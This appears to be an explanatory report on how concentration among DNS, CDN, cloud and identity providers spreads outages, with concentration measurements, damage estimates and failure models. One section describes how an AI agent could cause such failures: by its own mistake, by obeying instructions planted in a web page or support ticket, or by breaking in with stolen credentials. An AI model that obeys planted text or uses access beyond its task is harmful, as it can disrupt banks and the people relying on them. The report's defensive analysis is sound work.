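# Internet infrastructure concentration and the damage an AI agent could do

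## What the four kinds of provider do and how a failure at one spreads

Internet infrastructure concentration is the degree to which many websites and online services rely on the same few companies. They rely mostly on four kinds of company. Domain Name System (DNS) providers translate names such as example.org into network addresses. Content delivery networks (CDNs) run servers around the world that sit between a website and its visitors, filtering traffic and serving copies of the site's pages. Cloud providers rent out the computers and storage on which the site runs. Identity providers check who a user or program is and issue proof that other services accept. *Internet Entropy* (Bowers and Zittrain, 2021) reported that the share of the 1,000 busiest websites served by the eight largest outside DNS providers rose from 24 percent in 2011 to about 62 percent in 2018.

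When one of these companies fails, thousands of otherwise unrelated sites can fail with it. The familiar causes are bugs, power cuts and human error. A newer cause is AI agents, which are AI models that use tools and credentials to take actions over many steps, with little or no human approval of each step.

### One request to a bank

When a customer types a bank's name into a browser, the browser first needs the site's network address. A DNS lookup supplies it from records that the bank's DNS provider holds. If that provider stops answering, the browser shows a message that it cannot find the site, even if the bank's servers are running normally. Some customers still get through for a while because their internet service provider stores recent answers and reuses them for a set time.

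The address that comes back often belongs to a CDN, not the bank. Cloudflare, one of the largest CDN companies, describes its service as a reverse proxy, a network of servers that receives each request first and either answers it or forwards it. A customer in Paris can load the front page from a copy in Paris even if the bank's own servers are in Los Angeles. The CDN can also decrypt incoming requests and encrypt the replies, which saves the bank computing work but means that passwords and balances pass through the CDN in readable form. When a CDN fails, the customer sees an error page instead of the bank's page. Bypassing the CDN is hard because it is designed to hide the address of the bank's own servers. Cloudflare (2025) acknowledged that its network could not route any traffic for part of an outage on 18 November 2025.

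The bank's programs and databases sit behind the CDN, often on machines rented from a cloud provider. If that provider fails, the site may load halfway, hang, or return a server error. On 20 October 2026 a cable fault cut the power to one of Google's London data centres. A misconfigured controller failed to start the backup generators, the batteries ran out within minutes, and customers had trouble for about six hours, according to Google Cloud (2026). Lloyds, Halifax, HSBC and Revolut all reported disruption that morning (ABC News, *Google Cloud outage hits UK banks*, 2026).

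The last step is signing in. In the arrangement that NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set out for US government systems, the user proves who they are to the identity provider, which creates a statement of the result, and the service checks that statement before letting the user in. A bank may handle this step itself for customers and still use an outside identity provider for its staff. If the provider stops, people who have already signed in can often carry on until their token, the digital proof of that sign-in, expires. Everyone else is unable to sign in, possibly including the engineers who would fix the problem. One identity provider can handle sign-in for many separately run services, so its failure locks people out of systems that are still working. Jacobson argues in *Why cloud service outages ripple across the internet* that organisations in this position come to a halt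 rather than slowing down gradually.

Each of the four providers is a critical dependency if the bank has no working substitute for it. If the bank has no substitute for any of them, it is reachable only when all four are working. If each worked 99.9 percent of the time, or failed for about nine hours a year, and the failures were independent, the bank would be unreachable for about 35 hours a year.

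### Control plane and data plane

Providers divide their systems into two parts. The data plane carries users' traffic: it answers lookups, serves pages, reads and writes files. The control plane changes settings and starts resources. Renting a new server is a control-plane action, and the server, once it is running, belongs to the data plane. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* traces the terms to routers, in which one part moves packets and another sets the rules for moving them. (AWS is Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business.)

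To start a single server, the control plane must find a physical machine with room, attach a network connection and a disk, issue credentials and apply security rules. The data plane has fewer parts, and AWS considers it less likely to fail. AWS therefore builds for what it calls static stability. A running server needs nothing from the control plane to stay up, or even to come back after a reboot, according to AWS's *Static stability*. *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS*, by the US bank Capital One, an AWS customer, applies the same idea to load balancers. If the page for reconfiguring a load balancer goes down, the balancer should keep distributing requests by its current settings.

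In November 2023, a data centre in Oregon lost power and Cloudflare lost much of its control plane, including the website and programming interfaces through which customers manage their settings. Traffic kept flowing. Prince (2023), in *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage*, reports that most of the control plane was back after about six hours and the last services after about 40. Cloudflare had intended the critical parts to keep running on two other data centres nearby, but some of them depended on two log-processing systems that ran only in the building without power. Its engineers had tested switching off each of the other two sites, but had never tested switching off this one completely.

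A customer that loses the control plane is in trouble if something else goes wrong before it returns. A bank, for example, may still be serving its customers normally, but it cannot add servers for a rush, replace a broken one, block a new attack or undo its own last change. AWS advises customers to rent spare capacity in advance so that recovery requires no control-plane action, but they then pay for that capacity even on days when nothing fails.

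Static stability helps when the control plane stops sending instructions, but not when it sends a wrong one. In February 2026, a Cloudflare cleanup job for unused blocks of network addresses treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every block. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks, roughly a quarter of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare, and connections timed out, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026). Wrong instructions are the more important kind of fault when assessing the risk from AI agents, because an agent that administers systems works through the control plane.

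### How the damage travels

The blast radius of a component is everything that stops working or is exposed when the component fails or an intruder takes it over. Engineers try to keep it small by building systems out of parts that fail separately, which AWS's *Fault tolerance and fault isolation* describes as fault containers. Two incidents from 2026 show where failures still spread between these parts.

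On 2 February an automated job at Azure, Microsoft's cloud, switched off anonymous access to some of Microsoft's own storage to reduce accidental exposure of data. Because of a fault in the targeting data, the job also hit storage that has to be open because new virtual machines (software-based rented computers) download set-up files from it. Customers in many regions could no longer start or scale machines. Tasks on the code-hosting site GitHub, which Microsoft owns, also queued and timed out, so the failure reached developers with no Azure account. Microsoft had started releasing the change region by region, but a defect in the health check let it spread quickly. Engineers stopped the job after three and a quarter hours. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), the impact went "beyond the intended blast radius" and customers could have done nothing to avoid it.

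The repair then caused a second failure. When the storage reopened, all the blocked work resumed at once and overloaded the service that gives programs their identities. Other software automatically retried the failed requests, which multiplied the load. Routing systems moved the retries from the East US region to West US, which became overloaded too. Adding servers did not help. Engineers had to remove all the traffic and restore it gradually, and they finished twelve hours after the first fault.

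A similar failure occurred in London in October, when one of the region's three zones lost power. Cloud companies sell zones as separate so that a customer can survive the loss of one. But work from the failed zone moved to the other two and filled them, and control systems for the whole region kept waiting for responses from components that had no power. About 45 percent of customer installations of Looker, a Google data-analysis product that depends on two other Google services, stopped responding. Some customers who had set up a fallback in another zone found no capacity there. In both incidents, a list of the provider's direct customers, or of the machines in one building, would have badly understated how far the failure spread.

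### Why customers gather at a few providers

Banks have good reasons to use outside providers instead of running everything themselves. Large providers can charge less because they spread their costs over many customers, and Nottingham notes in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* that scale can make a service possible that would not be viable otherwise. A CDN also helps protect a bank from attackers who flood its website with junk traffic until it collapses, because the CDN has far more capacity to absorb the flood than a single bank does.

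Skilled staff are also scarce. Nottingham gives the example of email, where anyone may run a mail server but spam defences have become so complicated that most organisations pay a specialist. Phokeer (2025), in *How Consolidation is Eroding Internet Resilience*, points out that many providers also combine DNS, CDN, flood protection and hosting in one product, which is convenient but lets a bad setting in one layer affect the next.

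The big providers also have better uptime, at least for the individual customer. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that outages in the US and Britain have fallen since about 2022 on Downdetector, a site that collects users' complaints about failed services. Complaints are a rough measure and don't show what caused an outage, but they don't suggest that moving to large providers has made the ordinary website less reliable.

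Sharing a provider makes failures coincide. If 100 banks each run their own systems and each fail for ten hours a year, at unrelated times, two or more will be down together only about 0.6 percent of the time. If all 100 instead rely on one provider that fails for two hours a year, each bank's downtime falls by four fifths, but for those two hours nobody can pay from an account at any of them. Bowers and Zittrain make the same point, noting that a crash in Bank of America's deposit service does not take down Capital One's unless both depend on the same supplier.

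Nottingham does not conclude that concentration always makes things worse. A large operator has backups that a small one could not afford, and customers can in principle switch providers or use two at once. But he also observes that the backups usually share the same code, control plane and administrative habits. Any of these can produce a common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables several supposedly independent parts.

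### Where an AI agent comes in

In November 2026, Microsoft's email, US air traffic control and the bank Chase all had serious failures within a week. *Wait, Why Did Every Major Bank Just Go Down?* (Tangermann, 2026) described widespread speculation that AI was responsible. Microsoft said that its AI had played no part. After a preliminary review, it attributed its own failure to a latent defect, meaning a fault that does no harm until particular conditions occur together, in software first deployed in July. US officials had no evidence that the outages were connected or deliberate, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). Haranas attributes the year's major cloud outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems.

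An agent could still cause such a failure in three ways. The simplest is a mistake by an agent that a company has authorised to change its systems. The Azure job picked the wrong targets without any AI involved, and an agent with the same permissions could make the same error, perhaps while improvising a fix that no engineer had reviewed.

An outsider could also misuse an authorised agent's access by planting instructions in a web page or support ticket that the agent reads, or by stealing its credentials. The provider's logs would then show a valid account performing permitted actions. An agent without permission could instead break in, with or without a person directing it.

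Better training and testing of a company's own agents reduces honest mistakes and makes deception harder, but does not protect against a stolen password or somebody else's agent. Limits on what any one account can change, and how fast, apply in all three cases, provided the intruder cannot remove them.

Past outages are useful evidence about agents because an agent's mistake would spread through the same dependencies as anyone else's. They are weaker evidence about break-ins. An outage is a temporary loss of service, and during the London failure Revolut could assure its customers that their money and data were safe. An intruder may also cause a loss of secrecy, which is irreversible once the data has been copied, or a loss of correctness, which can go unnoticed while systems appear to work normally.

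| Provider | Loss of service | Loss of secrecy | Loss of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS | The browser cannot find the bank | An intruder sees which names people look up | The bank's name leads to someone else's server |
| CDN | An error page replaces the site | An intruder reads decrypted traffic | Customers receive altered pages |
| Cloud | Pages hang or return errors | An intruder copies account records | Balances or backups change or disappear |
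| Identity provider | Nobody new can sign in | An intruder reads whatever a stolen identity can open | Services accept false proof of who someone is |

The bottom right cell is probably the worst. Every token must be signed with a secret key to be valid. Whoever holds that signing key may be able to pass as any user at every service that accepts it, without causing an outage that would alert anyone.

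Few banks are likely to go back to running all four layers themselves, and no provider can rule out every bug or intruder. Defenders therefore have to decide which defences would reduce the damage most, and to do that they first need to find out who depends on whom.

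## Measuring how much depends on a few providers

Measuring who depends on whom starts with a list of services. A bank would list its own services and those of its suppliers, and a regulator might list every bank in the country. Researchers studying the whole web usually use a public ranking of popular websites, such as Tranco, or Google's lists of the sites Chrome users visit most in each country. They then identify the companies each site depends on and calculate how unevenly the sites are spread across those companies.

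### Tracing a service to its providers

In 2016 an attack on the DNS provider Dyn made many well-known sites unreachable. Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal (2020), in *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services*, asked how many other sites were exposed in the same way, and their method is still a good template. They took the top 100,000 sites in the Alexa ranking and looked for outside providers at three layers. They identified each site's DNS provider by looking up the name servers that hold its records, and its CDN by loading the front page and tracing where the site's own images and scripts came from. They read each site's certificate to find its certificate authority, the company that vouches to browsers that they have reached the real site.

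To count how many sites depend on an outside provider, researchers must first work out which name servers are run in-house, and a single test can get this wrong. YouTube's name servers carry Google's name, so comparing names would make Google an outside supplier to YouTube, which it owns. Twitter's administrative DNS records pointed to Dyn, so comparing those records would have made Dyn look like part of Twitter. Kashaf and colleagues combined several tests. They treated a name server as in-house if it shared the site's domain or if its domain appeared on the site's certificate. They treated it as outside if its administrative records differed from the site's or if at least 50 sites used it. On 100 sites checked by hand, the combined tests made no mistakes, whereas comparing administrative records alone was right only 56 percent of the time. They excluded 18 percent of the sites in the study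 because they could not classify all the name servers.

Merging names that belong to one company also prevents a site from appearing to have a backup provider when it doesn't. For example, Alibaba runs name servers under both alicdn.com and alibabadns.com, so a site that uses both still depends on one provider.

The next step is to mark the critical dependencies. For DNS and CDNs, Kashaf and colleagues called an outside provider critical if the site had no second one at that layer. A browser may ask a certificate authority whether it has revoked a site's certificate, so they called the authority critical unless the site supplied a recent answer from it. Both tests are rough. A site with two CDNs counts as having a backup even if one delivers only pictures and the other delivers the login page. A browser that gets no answer about a certificate often loads the page anyway, so the figures for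 certificate authorities probably overstate the damage from an outage.

Finally, the researcher repeats the lookups for the providers themselves, because a site can depend on a company it has never dealt with. In 2016, Pinterest used the CDN Fastly, which used Dyn, so the attack on Dyn also took Pinterest down. *Analysis of DNS Dependencies and their Security Implications in Australia* (2024) gives the example of Glen Eira, a council in Melbourne. Its website uses name servers from the telecoms company Optus, and through Optus it is exposed to outages at Akamai, a CDN company it does not use directly.

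A site that depends on a provider in two ways is counted once. Suppose 60 sites use a DNS provider directly, 50 use a CDN that relies on it, and 20 of these sites do both. Then 90 sites depend on the provider, not 110. If the CDN adds a second DNS provider, the 30 sites that relied on the first one only through the CDN still depend on it, but no longer critically.

### Top-k share and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

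The simplest summary of such a count is the top-k share, the combined share of the k largest providers, but it doesn't show how that total divides among them. In both Azerbaijan and Hong Kong, five hosting companies serve 59 percent of the top sites, according to *Formalizing Dependence of Web Infrastructure* (Habib, Ruth and colleagues, 2025). The two largest serve 42 and 5 percent in Azerbaijan, and 33 and 12 percent in Hong Kong, so a failure at the largest would do more harm in Azerbaijan.

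The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) captures this difference. It sums the squares of all providers' percentage shares, so large providers count far more than small ones. A market with one provider scores 10,000, one with five equal providers scores 2,000, and one with a thousand equal providers scores 10. Azerbaijan's two largest hosts contribute 1,789 and Hong Kong's contribute 1,233. Dividing the index by 10,000 gives the probability that two services picked at random share a provider, which is useful for thinking about simultaneous failures.

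Competition authorities use the index to judge mergers. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 US merger guidelines, calls a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. The US used the same threshold from 1982 until 2010, when it raised it to 2,500, which some internet studies still use. Both thresholds mark the point at which a merger is likely to harm competition. They don't measure the risk of outages, and nobody has shown that an internet with an HHI of 1,700 is safe.

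The HHI also doesn't account for links between providers. If four CDNs each have 25 percent of the market, the index is 2,500 whether they are independent or all rely on the same DNS company. *Structural Concentration in Weighted Networks* (Riso and Zoia, 2026) proposes an index that measures the fraction of all possible provider pairs that are linked, with the pairs weighted by size. If a link means a shared supplier, the four CDNs score 0 when no two share a supplier, one sixth when only two do, and 1 when all four use the same one. The name of the shared supplier is more useful to a defender than the score.

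### A worked example from February 2026

In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) studied how often websites block automated browsers, which required identifying the companies that serve the sites. They looked up the million domains on the Tranco list of 25 February 2026. Of these, 893,411 returned at least one address record, the DNS entry that gives a network address, for a total of 1,472,477 records. They matched 93.8 percent of the records to an owner and merged variants of the same company's name, such as "Cloudflare London, LLC" and "Cloudflare, Inc."

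Cloudflare held 40.0 percent of the matched records and Amazon 16.9 percent. The squares of these shares are 1,600 and 286, which add up to 1,886, already above the 1,800 mark. The next eight companies, from Fastly at 2.3 percent to DigitalOcean at 0.8 percent, add about 23. The other 30 percent of the records belong to owners with no more than 0.8 percent each, so they add at most 24. The full index is between about 1,909 and 1,933, which means two records picked at random have a 19 percent chance of belonging to the same company.

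Small choices can change the result. If the total includes the unmatched records, Cloudflare's share falls to 37.6 percent and Amazon's to 15.9 percent. The squares of these shares add up to 1,667. If the unmatched records belong to many small owners, the full index is about 1,700, which is now below the mark.

Counting records rather than domains also affects the shares. Each domain had 1.6 records on average, so a company that returns several addresses for each site counts for more than one that returns a single address. An address identifies only the company that the visitor reaches first, so a site that runs on Amazon's machines behind Cloudflare counts wholly as Cloudflare's. Amazon's share combines the servers it rents out with its CDN.

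A list of a million domains also includes many that few people visit. Cloudflare had more of the records than Amazon across the full list, but among the 1,000 busiest domains Amazon had 32.0 percent and Cloudflare 14.5 percent. Gundelach and colleagues suggest that smaller sites choose Cloudflare because it has free and cheap plans.

### Studies from before 2025

The older studies' market shares are out of date, but the studies remain the best evidence on critical and indirect dependence. In January 2020, 89 percent of the sites that Kashaf and colleagues examined depended critically on at least one outside DNS provider, CDN or certificate authority. For DNS alone, the figure was 85 percent, but only 28 percent among the 100 busiest sites, which can more easily afford a second provider or their own name servers. Despite the Dyn attack, critical dependence on outside DNS providers grew overall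 by 4.7 percentage points between 2016 and 2020, and the share of sites that depended critically on one of the three largest rose from 29 to 40 percent.

Counting indirect dependence made the numbers much larger, mainly because of certificate authorities. The DNS company DNSMadeEasy was directly critical for 1 percent of the sites, but for 25 percent once the researchers included sites that depended on it through DigiCert, the largest certificate authority. With such links included, three DNS providers were critical for 72 percent of the sites. The 72 percent figure is best treated as an upper limit, because it holds only if a failed certificate check blocks the page.

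Fifteen of the 86 CDNs relied on a single outside DNS provider, but they served only 1.5 percent of the sites that used a CDN, because the large CDNs mostly ran their own DNS. This dependence therefore put far fewer sites at risk than the Dyn attack might suggest.

Kashaf and colleagues also studied two groups of organisations outside the ranking. Of 200 large US hospitals, 46 percent depended critically on an outside DNS provider. Of 23 companies that make smart-home products, 21 used outside DNS, but only eight were critically dependent, because the other 13 had products that could work locally. Whether a dependency is critical therefore depends on what the product can still do without the provider, which cannot be determined from a DNS lookup.

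Kumar, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Third-party Service Dependencies and Centralization Around the World*, applied similar tests to the 500 most popular sites in each of 50 countries, or 15,774 different sites. They connected through a server in each country because a site may use different providers in different places. Wikipedia, for example, used one certificate authority in Germany and another in the US. The share of sites that depended on outside providers ranged from 15 to 80 percent. Critical dependence was both lowest and highest in China, at 9 percent for CDNs and 61 percent for DNS, so a single figure for the country would mean little.

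They also reported that three providers served an average of 91 percent of the sites and that Google alone served 72 percent. The other studies found a far smaller share for Google. The difference may arise because the 72 percent is a share of the sites that use a CDN rather than of all sites. AquaLab's *Consolidation in Internet Infrastructure*, a later summary by the same group at Northwestern University, gives Google 70 percent of the sites that use a CDN.

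### Newer measurements

Habib and colleagues cover more countries than anyone before them. For the 10,000 most visited sites in each of 150 countries, 588,000 domains in all, they recorded who owned the addresses of the web servers and name servers and who had issued the certificates. They did this in May 2023 and repeated only the hosting part in May 2025, so their DNS and certificate figures are somewhat old.

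Their score measures how much the observed pattern would have to change for every site to have its own provider, and it is almost equal to the HHI. On the HHI's scale, hosting in 2023 ranged from 411 in Iran, where the largest provider had 14 percent of the sites, to 3,548 in Thailand, where Cloudflare had 60 percent. The US was in the middle at 1,358. The average across countries was 1,429 for hosting and 1,379 for DNS. The two averages are similar partly because most sites buy both services from the same company.

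Certificates were more concentrated, with an average of 2,007, and seven authorities accounted for 98 percent of the sites. Habib and colleagues do not consider this entirely bad, because small authorities often struggle to meet the operational requirements and each additional authority gives attackers another target. *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (2025) found that only 22 percent of the certificates for domains in the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India and China, came from authorities outside the US.

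By May 2025, Cloudflare's share of hosting had grown in all but four of the 150 countries, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. In Brazil it went from 36 to 46 percent, and the country's score rose from 1,446 to 2,354. Some of this may come from changes in which sites are popular. Of all the sites on a country's lists for the two years, an average of only 37 percent were on both.

Phokeer reports a similar trend for CDNs alone. Their HHI among the 10,000 most visited sites worldwide rose from 2,448 in June 2021 to 3,410 in late 2025.

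A country with a low score can still depend on another country's providers. Turkmenistan had the second-lowest hosting score in 2023, but Russian companies hosted 33 percent of its top sites and local companies only 4 percent. A dispute with Russia could affect many of those Russian providers at once, even though they are separate companies.

Governments don't seem more careful than businesses. AquaLab compared countries whose governments have little choice of provider with countries whose governments chose to concentrate their services. In both groups, the median government domain had one DNS provider.

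### Tool servers for AI agents

AI agents add another layer of dependence. Many connect to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic developed, and the tools often run on remote servers.

Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to connect to 179 such servers from two public directories. The paper came out in September 2026, but the measurements date from June 2025. Only 76 responded, and 65 of those (85.5 percent) had Cloudflare addresses. The HHI was 7,360, about four times the US mark.

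The choice of sample explains much of this. Of the 179 servers, 150 came from Smithery, a commercial directory that also hosts servers, and all 56 of the Smithery servers that responded ran on Smithery's own platform. The other 20 servers that responded came from the official MCP directory. If all the Smithery servers sit behind Cloudflare, as their shared domain suggests, then so do nine of the other 20, and the HHI for those 20 is 2,750. That is still high, but 20 servers are too few to describe the industry. The sample also leaves out companies' private servers and weights every server equally, regardless of how many agents use it.

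Besides sharing a network, Smithery's 56 servers sit behind the platform's central sign-in gateway. A fault there could cut agents off from all of them even if Cloudflare and the servers themselves were working. The gateway is a sensible security measure, since seven of the 20 other servers let anyone list their tools without signing in. But it keeps outside researchers from checking what the tools do. Sohail could not inspect 63 of the 76 servers because they required a sign-in.

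### How the answer changes with the denominator

Published figures for a single company can differ several-fold and all be correct, because they can be shares of different totals. A November 2025 article in Quartz, a business news site, reported that Cloudflare sat in front of 20 percent of the web, and that more than 80 percent of the sites that use a reverse proxy rely on Cloudflare alone.

| What the share is a share of | Date | Cloudflare's share | Source |
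|---|---|---|---|
| Matched address records, busiest million domains | February 2026 | 40.0% | Gundelach and colleagues |
| All address records, busiest 1,000 domains | February 2026 | 14.5% | Gundelach and colleagues |
| The 10,000 busiest sites | February 2026 | 21% | Gundelach and colleagues |
| All websites | November 2025 | 20% | Quartz |
| Sites that use a reverse proxy | November 2025 | over 80% | Quartz |
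| The 10,000 most visited sites in Brazil | May 2025 | 46% | Habib and colleagues |
| MCP servers that responded | June 2025 | 85.5% | Sohail |

Ranking providers by spending gives yet another order. According to Quartz, Amazon, Microsoft and Google receive about 62 percent of global spending on cloud infrastructure. In Gundelach and colleagues' count, the same three companies hold 20.3 percent of the matched address records, and Microsoft holds only 1.4 percent. Much of what companies rent from a cloud provider, such as storage and payroll systems, never handles requests from the public web.

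Traffic would be a better guide to how many people notice an outage, but outsiders can rarely measure it. Quartz says in one place that Cloudflare handles a fifth of web traffic and in another that it handles a fifth of the web. Cloudflare's share of traffic would match its share of sites only if the sites behind it were as busy, on average, as all sites. That seems unlikely in general because traffic is very uneven. Habib and colleagues estimate that the 10,000 most visited sites receive 70 to 80 percent of all web traffic, so a count of a million sites mostly describes sites with few visitors.

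Liu, Ji and Lin (2026), in *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts*, show how much such choices can change an index. Using public blockchain data, they calculated HHIs from 109 to 2,336 for the holders of one digital token, depending on decisions such as which holders to include and whether to merge accounts with the same owner. They recommend reporting a range instead of a single number, which is also good advice for measuring concentration among internet providers. The denominator should also fit the purpose. A regulator worried about payments should weight each bank by the payments it handles, even though no public scan records them.

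### What outside measurement misses

Scanning a website from outside does not show how its providers work internally. *Hosting Industry Centralization and Consolidation* (2021) notes that DNS providers rarely share their internal configurations. The two log-processing systems that brought down much of Cloudflare's control plane in 2023 would not have appeared in any of these studies. A private system with no public address, such as a bank's internal ledger, would not appear either.

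Scans can also miss more sites on some providers than on others. When Gundelach and colleagues loaded the 10,000 busiest sites with four automated browser set-ups, 37 percent of the sites on Cloudflare and 26 percent of those on Akamai blocked at least one set-up, compared with 5 percent on Google. A researcher who identifies CDNs by loading pages may therefore undercount the largest ones, though DNS lookups don't have this problem. The team also reviewed 81 web-measurement papers and found that 83 percent did not mention blocking.

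The largest gap in these measurements is probably sign-in, because none of the studies above counts identity providers. A scan can find a button for signing in with a Google account, but not the service a bank uses to verify its own staff. Quartz points out that many organisations that run nothing on Azure still rely on Microsoft to verify credentials. It puts the number of sign-ins that pass through Microsoft, Amazon and the identity company Okta at hundreds of millions a day, but their market share can't be calculated without a worldwide total.

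An organisation can fill some of these gaps from its own records. Sign-in logs, supplier contracts, bills and lists of outgoing network connections often reveal dependencies that no outsider could find. It has to ask its suppliers which other companies they rely on, and Kashaf and colleagues recommend that providers give their customers this information.

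## Estimating how far one failure or break-in would reach

A provider's market share shows how many services use it, but not how much damage a failure would do. A simple estimate of that damage multiplies the number of services that critically depend on the provider, the share of the provider that one change can reach, and the time until service returns. The result is in service-hours, where one service-hour is one service down for one hour.

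### A worked estimate

Suppose a country has 1,000 equally important services. One provider serves 20 percent of them, or 200, and 80 percent of those, or 160, have no substitute. If a bad change reaches all of the provider's systems and lasts three hours, the damage is 160 × 1 × 3 = 480 service-hours. If the provider releases the same change to 1 percent of its systems first and undoes it after 15 minutes, the damage is 160 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.4 service-hours, which is 1,200 times less even though the provider's market share is the same.

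The inputs are rarely this certain, so it is better to give a range. If one change could reach 10 to 100 percent of the provider and the outage could last one to 12 hours, the damage is between 16 and 1,920 service-hours.

The share that one change can reach is the hardest input for an outsider to find. *The Internet Runs on Names* (2026) concluded that only the reach of each provider's internal dependencies and the services it covered had limited the damage from the outages at AWS, Azure and Cloudflare in late 2025. It seems safest to assume 100 percent unless the provider can demonstrate a lower limit. For an AI agent, the relevant share is everything its credentials let it change before somebody stops it, which may be far more than its task requires.

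The formula also leaves out the kind of overload that spread the Azure and London failures. *Overload-Based Cascades in Multiplex Flow Networks with Partial Functionality* (İrsoy and Yağan, 2026) models this process. When machines fail, the surviving ones share their load equally. Any that are now over capacity fail too, and this repeats until no more fail. Suppose ten servers can each carry 100 units and normally carry 80. If two fail, the other eight carry exactly 100 each and survive. If three fail, the other seven would have to carry about 114 each, so they all fail. A change that directly reaches 30 percent of these servers should therefore count as reaching 100 percent.

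Engineers can check this kind of estimate on a small scale. In *Model Discovery and Graph Simulation*, Krasnovsky and Zorkin (2025) mapped which services in a test social network call which others, then simulated randomly losing 30 percent of its containers, the separate packages in which the services run. The simulation predicted that 16.1 percent of requests would succeed. When they shut down containers in the running application, 18.6 percent succeeded. Losing 30 percent of the containers stopped more than 80 percent of requests because most requests need several services. The application had only 12 main services and a moderate load, so the test is weak evidence about overload or about a whole cloud region.

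### Average loss and extreme loss

Concentration can make the worst day of outages worse without changing the average day. Suppose every provider has a 1 percent chance of being down on any given day. If one provider serves all 1,000 services, an average of 10 services are down each day. The average is the same if 100 providers serve 10 services each and fail independently. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the daily number varies around the average, is 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 99.5, for the single provider. For the 100 providers it is 10 × √(100 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 9.95.

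The comparison is unfair to large providers if they are more reliable. If the small ones fail five times as often, the average rises to 50 services a day.

| Arrangement | Average services down | Standard deviation | Days a year with any service down | Services down on a typical year's worst day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider, 1% daily failure chance | 10 | 99.5 | about 4 | 1,000 |
| 100 providers, 1% each | 10 | 9.95 | about 231 | about 50 |
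| 100 providers, 5% each | 50 | 21.8 | about 363 | about 120 |

A bank that cares only about its own uptime is clearly better off with the large provider, which means about four bad days a year instead of 18 with the unreliable small ones. A regulator may reasonably disagree, because the harm can grow faster than the number of services down. If only one bank in ten is down, many people can still pay with another card.

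Squaring the number of services down is a crude way to represent this. On that measure, the single provider causes an average of 10,000 units of harm a day, while the 100 unreliable providers together cause 2,975. The small providers would have to fail nearly ten times as often as the large one before the large one caused less harm. For services that people can easily do without for a day, such as games, the plain average is probably the better measure.

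Research on financial firms also suggests that large providers have to be much better to justify the concentration. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Asensio, Bouveret and Harris for the European Securities and Markets Authority. In the study's simplified model, moving to the cloud made the financial system more resilient only if the cloud providers were significantly more resilient than the individual firms.

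### Random failure and deliberate attack

These averages assume that failures are random, so they can understate the damage from an attacker, who chooses where to strike. Suppose one provider serves 200 of the 1,000 services and 80 others serve 10 each. A provider picked at random serves about 12 services on average, but an attacker who picks the largest can stop up to 200, about 16 times as many.

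Large providers usually have better defences, which partly offsets this. But an attacker who wants to stop as many services as possible does better by attacking the largest provider if the chance of success there is more than a twentieth of the chance at a small one. The attacker can also look for the change that reaches furthest and wait until few engineers are on duty. An estimate for a deliberate attack, whether by a person or an agent, should therefore use the largest share that one account can reach rather than the average share in past accidents.

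*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) is the classic study of this difference. Their map of the internet had 6,209 networks, such as those of internet service providers, and about 12,200 links between them. They removed networks from the map and measured the average number of steps on the shortest path between any two that remained. Removing 2.5 percent of the networks at random did not change this average. Removing the 2.5 percent with the most links more than tripled it, and removing about 3 percent in this way broke the map into fragments.

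Most networks on the map have only one or two links, so random removal mostly hits networks that few others depend on. In a comparison network whose members all had similar numbers of links, removing the best-connected ones did hardly more damage than removing members at random.

*Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* criticises the use of such maps to predict attacks. Each point on the map is a whole company and each link is a business relationship, so it is unclear what physically disabling one point would mean. The map also leaves out how routing systems detect a broken connection and find another route. The first objection is weaker for control-plane failures, since a wrong instruction can switch off much of a company's network at once. But the study's specific thresholds shouldn't go into a damage estimate, because it measured paths between networks rather than working services and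 its map is more than 25 years old.

Newer studies of particular systems find the same pattern. *SPARC* (2026) examined the electrical substations that supply internet exchanges, the buildings where networks connect to each other. In Frankfurt, cutting off half of the city's exchange connections took the removal of 9 of 26 substations (35 percent) when starting with those shared by the most connections, but 81 percent when removing them at random. Removing nine substations chosen for their centrality to the power grid cut off only 1.8 percent of the connections. The damage depended on how many exchange connections relied on each substation, which a map of the grid alone does not show.

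*Bitcoin Under Stress* (2026) found that 72 to 92 percent of long-distance cables would have to fail at random to critically disrupt the Bitcoin network, but only 20 percent if the most central cables failed first. In an attack on the five largest hosting networks, losing 5 percent of routing capacity was enough, though this figure isn't directly comparable with the others because it measures capacity rather than cables.

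### Common-cause failure and the beta-factor model

The benefit of using many providers depends on whether they fail separately. Nuclear engineers have studied this problem for decades because a reactor with several backup pumps is not much safer if one fault can stop them all. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) gives the example of maintenance crews who do not properly seal the pumps' control cabinets. The pumps keep working until a steam leak makes the room humid, and then several may fail together.

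In *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand separates the root cause, which explains why one item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why the others failed too. Analysts look for coupling factors by checking what the items have in common, such as software, staff, procedures or location. Two DNS providers, for example, might run the same open-source program or employ the same contractor.

The simplest way to put a number on this is the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the fraction of each provider's failures that come from a shared cause and take down the others too. If each of two providers is down a fraction p of the time, then

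probability that both are down = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that separate failures overlap. If each provider is down 1 percent of the time and they share 10 percent of their failures, both are down 0.001 + 0.000081 of the time, or about 0.11 percent. Without shared failures, it would be 0.01 percent. A customer who uses both providers can expect to lose both for about nine and a half hours a year instead of 53 minutes.

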